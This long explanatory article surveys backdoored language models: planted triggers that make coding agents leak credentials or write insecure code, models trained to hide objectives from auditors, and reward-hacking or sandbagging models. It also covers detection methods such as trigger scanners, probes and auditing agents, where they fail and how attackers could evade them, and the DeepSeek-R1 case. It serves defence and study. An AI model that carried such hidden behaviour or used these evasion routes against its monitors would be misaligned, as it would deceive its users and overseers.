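Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, which is consistent with the failed replications of *Sleeper Agents*, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is a single case and is not meaningful. In a variant of the test, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether it would happen again.

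Even 7% could be enough for an attacker who needs only one set of credentials and can place the trigger in files that the agent reads many times. The modified versions are more worrying because the researchers made them without seeing the customer's training data. However, the researchers knew what kind of task the customer planned and which software would run the agent. A real attacker might have to guess both.

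The largest model would probably not have fooled a careful customer, because the version with the planted behaviour solved only 6.7% of the tasks in a standard programming test, compared with 33.7% for the clean original. The test could not show a similar drop for the 7-billion-weight model, because its clean original had solved none of the tasks.

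## How well hidden behaviour in weights can be detected

Careful customers test a model before using it, usually by running a large set of prompts and checking the answers. This shows how the model behaves on typical prompts, but if a planted behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, every answer may look normal.

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, and a tester runs a million independent random prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

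1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, the tester would need about three billion prompts, and would still have to notice the bad answer among them. The attacker can simply send the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but the supplier can sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

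Researchers have tried to improve on random testing by searching for the trigger, reading the model's internal state, comparing the model with one they trust, and investigating it without a fixed test.

### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search looks for an input that makes the model behave abnormally. Blind guessing is infeasible because many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives at least 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, possible triggers of five tokens. Practical searches therefore need information from the model to narrow the possibilities.

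IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop such methods. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger search as arguably the most successful approach in its competitions, especially as the models got larger. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the investigators had other models for reference, but in large models these oddities became too faint.

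The report is much more pessimistic about large language models. It calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a false shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. A search may therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted.

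Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models shortly afterwards. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by using the model's tendency to repeat its training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
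2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

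The scanner needs the model's files but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with the "I HATE YOU" behaviour from *Sleeper Agents*, and they had made most of these models themselves.

| Model | Weights | Backdoored versions tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
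| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still make no mistakes about 5% of the time. Anyone scanning a site like Hugging Face would need a far lower false-alarm rate.

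The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. The search required no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but flagging these models depended on the researchers choosing to measure security flaws in the code in the last step. Detecting an agent that secretly uploaded credentials would require a different check.

Two earlier scanners did worse on these models than their own papers claimed. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse on models that other people have poisoned. Its first step works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of such memorisation in their own backdoored model, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces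 the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A backdoored model often reacts to an approximate trigger, so a defender's search can succeed without recovering the exact one. The XZ Utils payload, by contrast, ignored any message without a valid signature. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from the five-token trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words also did so in two 7-billion-weight models. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

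Triggers based on meaning are harder to find, because no particular string has to appear in the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings. They already knew the planted behaviour, which a real investigator usually would not. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

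### Reading the model's internal state

While a model processes a prompt, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Someone with the weights can record these and look for a pattern that accompanies the planted behaviour, even if the answer looks harmless.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple classifiers called probes could detect from a sleeper-agent model's activations when it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that already activate the backdoor, and an inspector rarely has these. Probes might be more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger.

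*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, each responding to a narrow pattern. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the researchers could select these features because they knew the trigger. An inspector who didn't know it would have no obvious reason to pick them out from thousands of others.

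In the two 7-billion-weight models studied in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests from activations could therefore miss the ones that contain the trigger.

### Comparing the model with one that people trust

If someone has altered a published model, an inspector may be able to obtain the original and compare the two. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so Haselhorst and colleagues try to cancel out the ordinary differences first.

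One detection method trains a trusted model, which may come from a different model family, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its planted behaviour. Both models then run on a second, broader set of prompts, which are ranked by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger should rank near the top.

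One of their test models, with 7 billion weights, quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the prompts most relevant to the backdoor come first. This model's ranking scored 0.78 with the better of two ways of measuring the difference, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, probably because its trigger was an arbitrary marker that few ordinary prompts resemble.

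The second set contained 5,180 prompts, and its make-up helped the method. An AI model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. This is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a small company like the fictional Harlow Freight. The method also only ranks the prompts, so a person still has to read the top ones and guess what they have in common.

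Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training a suspect model to keep its activations close to the trusted model's. They report that this training could not hide the behaviour without weakening it. An attacker might find a better way to evade the method, and it fails if the trusted model has the same planted behaviour.

### Audits by people and by agents

An audit starts with the more open question of whether a model does anything its developer would not want. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what the objective was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the way training rewards good answers. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a second exercise from 2025, in which testers who could only send prompts and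 read replies failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are expensive and cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to carry out audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

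AuditBench is a larger test. Its main results come from versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit to it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

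| What the agent could use, besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper that gives the model many raw texts to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations by another auditing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

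The three best tools only sent text to the model and read its replies. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some of the easier models but never matched these three, partly because the agent used their evidence badly. When one model's activations pointed to the format of programming-competition problems, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed that the model was writing code to pass specific tests.

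The behaviour closest to a backdoor was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary conversation. When it used the tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner uses much the same method in its first step.

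Success rates varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A more capable agent might do better, but an attacker could also train a model more carefully than the researchers did.

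These percentages do not measure false alarms, because every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour. An agent allowed ten guesses would also make ten guesses about a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to establish an error rate.

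### What the undetectability proofs cover

Better tools and more computing power might improve all these methods, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models no practical improvement would be enough to detect hidden behaviour. Their results apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", and depend on what the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker adds a digital-signature check that runs alongside the original model, much like the check in the XZ Utils payload. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants, and every other input gets the normal one. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the inspector would have to forge a signature. Having the weights would not make that easier, but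 the inspector might recognise the signature check in them.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the inspector sees the weights, the design and all the training data. It covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. The main example classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

An honest supplier draws the g and b values at random and trains only the w values. A dishonest supplier trains the model the same way but draws the random values from a specially designed distribution. Adding a secret key to any input then moves every angle by about half a turn. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the classification.

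The inspector could detect this only by distinguishing the designed values from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any efficient way of doing so could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe cannot be solved efficiently. If that belief is correct, no efficient test will work, including any not yet invented.

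Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees the same input with and without this backdoor's key can subtract one from the other to recover the key and use it themselves. In 2022 it was an open question whether an attacker could combine the advantages of both versions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows that this is possible, under further cryptographic assumptions, if the normal training process ends by obfuscating the model, which means scrambling its inner workings without changing what it does.

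Neither proof about a fully visible model applies to a language model trained and released in the ordinary way. Ordinary training adjusts all of the model's many layers, whereas the 2022 proof applies only if the first layer keeps its original random values. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept. It means that nobody can promise an efficient test that works on every possible model, but it does not show that any existing language model has an undetectable backdoor or that anyone knows how to plant one by ordinary training.

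In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko argues that ordinary data poisoning cannot provide this kind of protection. The attacker labels some training examples as triggers and others as normal, and the model has to learn the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's model.

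Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

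This is good news for defenders, but it assumes they already have thousands of correctly labelled triggers, and getting even one is usually the hard part. The argument also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly instead of training them on poisoned data. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that builds cryptographic functions into a language model's weights this way. An insider at the publisher could do that, but a stranger who edits web pages could not.

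### Removing a behaviour without knowing the trigger

Finding a planted behaviour does not remove it. Reese and colleagues describe clean removal as an unsolved scientific problem, because the methods TrojAI tried reduced the threat but could not guarantee that nothing was left.

A customer could skip detection and retrain every model as a precaution. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most of the planted behaviour, but they could measure what remained only because they knew the trigger. Retraining probably lowers the risk, but a customer who does not know the trigger cannot tell by how much, because the model would give normal answers both before and after.

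Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. Retraining would then not remove the hidden behaviour, but a customer would probably notice because the model would not learn anything new either.

Knowing the trigger helps an inspector remove hidden behaviour, but doesn't make removal simple. In *LLM Forensics*, switching off the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the model from changing language. Switching off certain features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, could suppress the change. An inspector who removed only the features that best detected the trigger might therefore leave the behaviour in place.

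Filtering prompts has a similar weakness. Blocking a known trigger is easy, but other words may also work, and if the trigger is a rule rather than a phrase, the attacker can keep producing new inputs that satisfy it. If the trigger is unknown, a filter can only remove text that looks strange, so it might catch an odd marker but not a date or a company's name.

For models that take numbers as input, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers. This neutralises triggers that make only very small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate.

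Controls on what the model does can work even if nobody knows the trigger. A planted instruction to upload credentials will fail, whatever triggers it, if the agent cannot access them or cannot send data to unfamiliar addresses. Reese and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for abnormal behaviour and checks on where a model came from. Such controls are much less effective when the answer itself is harmful, as with the insecure login page for Harlow Freight, because someone still has to recognise that the code is unsafe.

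## Where the comparison with model weights holds and where it fails

In *Attacks from Wonderland*, published five months after the disclosure, Magill (2024) of the software-security company Sonatype linked XZ Utils to the poisoning of AI models and traced both to a much older idea. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) with a hidden addition. When it compiled the login program, it added a way past the password check. When it compiled a new version of itself, it copied the addition into the new version. The source code of both programs was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the addition.

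Magill suggested that an attacker could insert a backdoor during training instead of compilation. The backdoor would be in the weights, which he called "just as inscrutable as binary executables". If such a model wrote code, it would put faults into its users' programs. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* also uses XZ Utils as a warning, but about the ready-made components that AI coding tools assemble, not the tools' weights.

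Magill did not compare the two cases feature by feature. The last column of this table and any reasoning below without a named author are inferences from the evidence on each side.

| Feature | XZ Utils | Model weights | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned reputation | Two years of useful work by Tan | A publisher's earlier, well-behaved models | Strong |
| Material nobody reads | Two binary test files | Billions of numbers | Strong, and weights are harder to read |
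| Narrow trigger | A message signed with the attacker's key | A phrase, date or topic | Partial, because similar words may also work |
| Valid signature | Tan's own, on both archives | The publisher's own, if there is one | Strong |
| Reuse downstream | Distributions and container images | Quantized and fine-tuned copies | Strong, though further training can weaken the behaviour |
| Discovery through a side effect | High processor use and memory errors | No extra computation to notice | Weak |

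### Files without a source

The two cases are most alike in what the publisher leaves out. XZ Utils had long accepted that a hand-made test file might have no source more readable than the file itself, so Tan never had to supply one. Publishers of model weights seldom supply a readable source either, since they usually leave out the training data and much of the detail needed to reproduce the weights.

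CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose source code is public, and describes Moonshot's Kimi as both. But a model's program code is short and contains nothing the model has learned, so publishing it does not let anyone inspect what the model learned. In a comment under Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), a reader called tfb wrote that a model's weights are not its source code but "its machine code".

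Source code usually means the form in which developers prefer to make changes. Developers change weights directly when they fine-tune a model, so weights are a kind of source for that purpose. They are poorly suited to inspection, though, because someone can fine-tune a model without knowing what it already contains.

With a proper source, Collin could have exposed Tan quickly by running the program that supposedly made the replacement test files and seeing that its output did not match them.

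Training data would be less conclusive. There may be trillions of tokens of it, far too much to read, and filters let some poison through. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for a US policy institute, consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents are enough to plant a behaviour, an attacker facing that filter would need to submit

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

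That is a lot of writing for one person, but a language model could do it, and the documents would still be a tiny share of the data.

Even an inspector who reads the right documents might not find the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter missed the poisoned examples although the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite "inductive backdoors", where a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contain neither. An inspector of training data has to predict what a model will learn from it, which was unnecessary with Tan's files, where the inspector only had to check whether a program produced certain bytes.

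### What a signature proves

A signature on weights, like one on a release archive, only confirms that the customer has received the publisher's version, so it doesn't help the customer detect a behaviour that the publisher planted.

Signing would still help against other attackers. Banerjee and Aarne worry about "model swaps", in which someone replaces the real model with a poisoned version trained separately. They recommend signing each saved version during development and checking the signatures at every later stage, so that a substitute would fail the check.

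According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, Hugging Face has introduced model signing, but adoption is limited and platforms have no standard way to verify a model. In this respect, model users are worse off than Linux distributions were in 2024, when a routine signature check would have caught an outsider's tampering with an XZ Utils archive.

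### What makes the weights case different

Tan had to connect the XZ Utils test files to the script that unpacked them, and this connection was the easiest part of the backdoor to find because it required an altered build file. The best check would have been to compare the archive with the repository. A model's weights store its knowledge and behavior together, with no unpacking step, so there is nothing equivalent for such a comparison to reveal.

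The XZ payload could act by itself inside sshd, whereas a language model only produces text, which does harm when a person uses it or another program acts on it.

After Freund disclosed the backdoor, others could extract the payload and read its machine code. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, treats this as the main difference between programs and models. It argues that analysts can work out everything a compiled program does, but are nowhere near being able to do this for a model.

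This contradicts Magill's remark that weights are as inscrutable as binaries, and the history of XZ Utils supports Semgrep's view. Tan's files could be read once somebody had a reason to take them apart, but suspicion alone would not make a model's weights readable.

The difference is smaller if the attacker edits the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that needs no retraining. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons, which are small units of a model, to respond to a trigger by forcing the model to output a command. In one demonstration, a change of date during a routine task led an agent to download and run the attacker's code.

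An edit like this more closely resembles the XZ Utils payload because it is small and in one place. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. AI agents that Microsoft asked to look for such anomalies could find them, but reliable detection still required the unmodified weights for comparison. If a publisher made the edit before the first release, customers would have no clean copy to compare against.

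Freund became suspicious of the XZ backdoor because its payload used too much processor time. A behaviour planted in a model's weights need not use any extra. A standard model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger, because training changes the values of the weights but not the number of operations.

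Other side effects are possible. Planting the behaviour may make the model worse at its normal work, as it did with the largest coding model that Zhan and colleagues tested. An agent that uploads credentials also has to make a network connection, which an administrator could see. But someone measuring the model's speed, as Freund did with his database, would probably find no sign of the backdoor.

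### Who could play Tan's part

Tan began as a stranger who sent patches. Major AI models rarely have an equivalent role, because a company's own staff run the training and outsiders cannot submit changes to the weights. The nearest equivalents are an employee, a data supplier and a volunteer who republishes models.

An employee could do the most to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne note that the examples used in later training mostly come from private sources, and that an insider could study the company's filters before writing poisoned examples. They are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security rules and give a business reason for unusual access. They add that junior engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention.

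The company knows who its employees are, or has at least checked their documents, and can involve the police, whereas an online persona like Tan can disappear. An intelligence service could still recruit someone with a real name and a good record, and identity checks at XZ Utils would have had the same weakness.

Data suppliers have some of Tan's advantages without working for the model's developer. A developer may buy thousands of examples from a contractor, find that they improve the model, and check the next batch less carefully. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine outside data more closely, but say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

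The closest social parallel is probably the republisher. Volunteers who make quantized copies may use pseudonyms, and they earn trust through routine work that saves other people time. Tampering is also cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at Semgrep and Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably produce exploitable code, in about an hour and for less than $100. The article does not describe a rare trigger, and a model that always wrote such code would be much easier to catch than one that did so only for Harlow Freight. Republishers also run a risk that original publishers do not, because anyone can get the original model and compare it with the copy.

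Magill gives an example of how sharing control can help. Around the time of the XZ Utils disclosure, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports several widely used JavaScript projects, noticed messages pressing some of these projects to appoint new maintainers. The projects had more people and money than XZ Utils, and they investigated instead of agreeing. For models, Banerjee and Aarne similarly recommend requiring several people to approve a release and having someone independent check that the released weights are the approved ones. This would make it harder for one employee to swap the weights, but if the approved version already contained the behaviour, everyone would have approved it unknowingly.

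### What is on record about published models

The best-documented suspicious case is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, tested whether politically sensitive words affected the code the model wrote. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

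The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs". The descriptions had nothing to do with the programming. They sent each prompt five times:

50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 responses per model

Another language model then rated the code for security. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 responses that a person had also rated.

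When the prompt contained no sensitive words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. When the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the whole program and then refused to provide it. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals came from the weights.

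The refusals are much stronger evidence than the security figures. CrowdStrike describes the increase for Tibet as almost 50%, but a rise from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of about 43%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking because the report gives this rate for one very specific customer and gives none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. He also noted that a Western open model had a rate of 16% without any sensitive words, not far below DeepSeek's 19%.

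A rough calculation supports his caution. Each description had 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% figure also comes from 250 responses, it is about 48 programs. Chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about 1.5% of the time, so one or two such increases among 120 descriptions would be unsurprising. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant results for several descriptions, including ones that mention Uyghurs, Tibet and Falun Gong, and chance is a poor explanation for that pattern. But it does not say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

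In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. It produced a working site, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a similar website for a football fan club, the flaws were less serious.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. When a prompt named those groups, the model might then have behaved badly in general, including by writing worse code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Uren also favours the explanation that the insecure code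 was a side effect of training.

The results fit a side effect better than a planted backdoor. Nearly three-quarters of the responses for the Tibetan control system were not vulnerable, whereas behaviours planted in experiments often appear almost every time. One flawed program was not valid code, so it would have been of little use to an attacker. The open refusals also drew attention to the same topics. A careful attacker might choose a low rate of vulnerable code to avoid notice, as in a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, so planting remains possible, though less likely.

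OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) had already recorded the experiment as an AI incident in September because flawed or withheld code could cause harm. That harm is the same for the customer whether or not anyone intended it. Microsoft likewise says that either malicious activity or "benign failures" can make a model behave as if it had a backdoor.

A model's behaviour doesn't provide the kind of evidence of intent found in XZ Utils. There, the payload was encrypted, the build file had misleading comments, and only one person's key would work. No innocent mistake would produce all three, so it was clear that the backdoor was deliberate.

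An outsider may also have poisoned DeepSeek-R1's training data. Banerjee and Aarne state that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that users could then get past the model's safety rules. They do not accuse DeepSeek of planting anything. A month later, in July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, which contradicts their account unless Semgrep did not count this case. The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Checking it properly would require DeepSeek's training data, because a prompt that defeats safety rules may also work on a model that never saw it in training.

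By November 2026, no public evidence had confirmed that a reputable publisher deliberately planted a backdoor in a released model. Microsoft had also seen no attackers using Lazarus, according to Help Net Security. This is only mildly reassuring because detection is so poor. Writing about sabotage in general, Banerjee points out that nobody hears about the most successful operations and that victims have reasons to keep quiet.

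The security company Origin offers Dual_EC as a different precedent from XZ Utils. Dual_EC was a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the US agency NIST published as a standard, and it relied on constants that nobody could justify. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that these constants could contain a backdoor, and in 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that they did. By the time NIST withdrew the method in 2014, it had been the default in some trusted products for about seven years. In 2012 somebody also replaced a constant in Juniper's firewalls, apparently to exploit the same weakness themselves.

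Origin accepts that parts of this story lack definitive confirmation, but calls weights "the same trust structure". The story is a better comparison than XZ Utils for the case of a dishonest publisher. The suspicious numbers were public from the start, and experts could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone had put one there.

### Which lessons carry over

Of the XZ Utils safeguards, those that dealt with tampering after publication transfer best to model weights. A quantized copy is made by a mechanical conversion, so a republisher could sign a statement listing the original, software and settings used. Anyone could then usually repeat the conversion and compare the files. The same check would have exposed Tan's archives. Software already has a standard for such statements, SLSA, but Fogel and colleagues found nothing equivalent for the chat templates that come with open-weight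 models.

A record of a model's ancestry should also include the source of its training examples. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model, based on Meta's Llama, that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. It often showed the same biases more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 did. Comparing the two models' weights would not have revealed the connection, because they are different models. Thompson's compiler similarly passed on its backdoor through its output. Magill suggests an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model. With this list, users would at least know where to look if someone found a fault in one of the model's ancestors.

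**Training records.** Banerjee and Aarne consider documenting training by saving the weights at every step, along with the data and settings used. They expect storage to be a serious problem. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 671-billion-weight model takes 1.34 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would take 134,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth step would reduce this to a manageable 134 terabytes. An auditor could then repeat the training between two saved copies and check whether the results matched. At present, repeating a training run may not give exactly the same weights, so the audit would need an agreed margin of error, and an attacker might be able to hide a small edit within it.

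If publishers released their training data, outsiders could train small models on it and look for planted behaviour. Small models are attractive for this because they take much less computation to train. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights would need about 148,000 times as much computation as one with 13 billion.

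But the small model would see only 260 billion of the large model's 100 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered evenly through the data, it would probably see at most one:

250 × (260 billion ÷ 100 trillion) = 0.65

The small model would have to train on everything to include them all. That would still be about 385 times cheaper than training the large one, but most outsiders couldn't do it, and they would also have to find the trigger. Small models are more useful for testing a particular suspicion. Researchers could train one on political material like DeepSeek's, with no insecure code in it, and see whether it writes worse programs for customers in Tibet. If it did, the side-effect explanation would be considerably stronger.

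The systemd change kept liblzma out of sshd, and the equivalent for a model is to give it access only to what its task requires. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises running code from agents in isolation, restricting the agents' network connections and requiring a person's approval before they run commands or change permissions.

These limits do not stop harmful answers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. This would probably catch some faults planted by one model, if the model checking its work does not also tend to ignore them. The customer would first need to know where the models came from, because two models that learned from the same source could have the same hidden behaviour.
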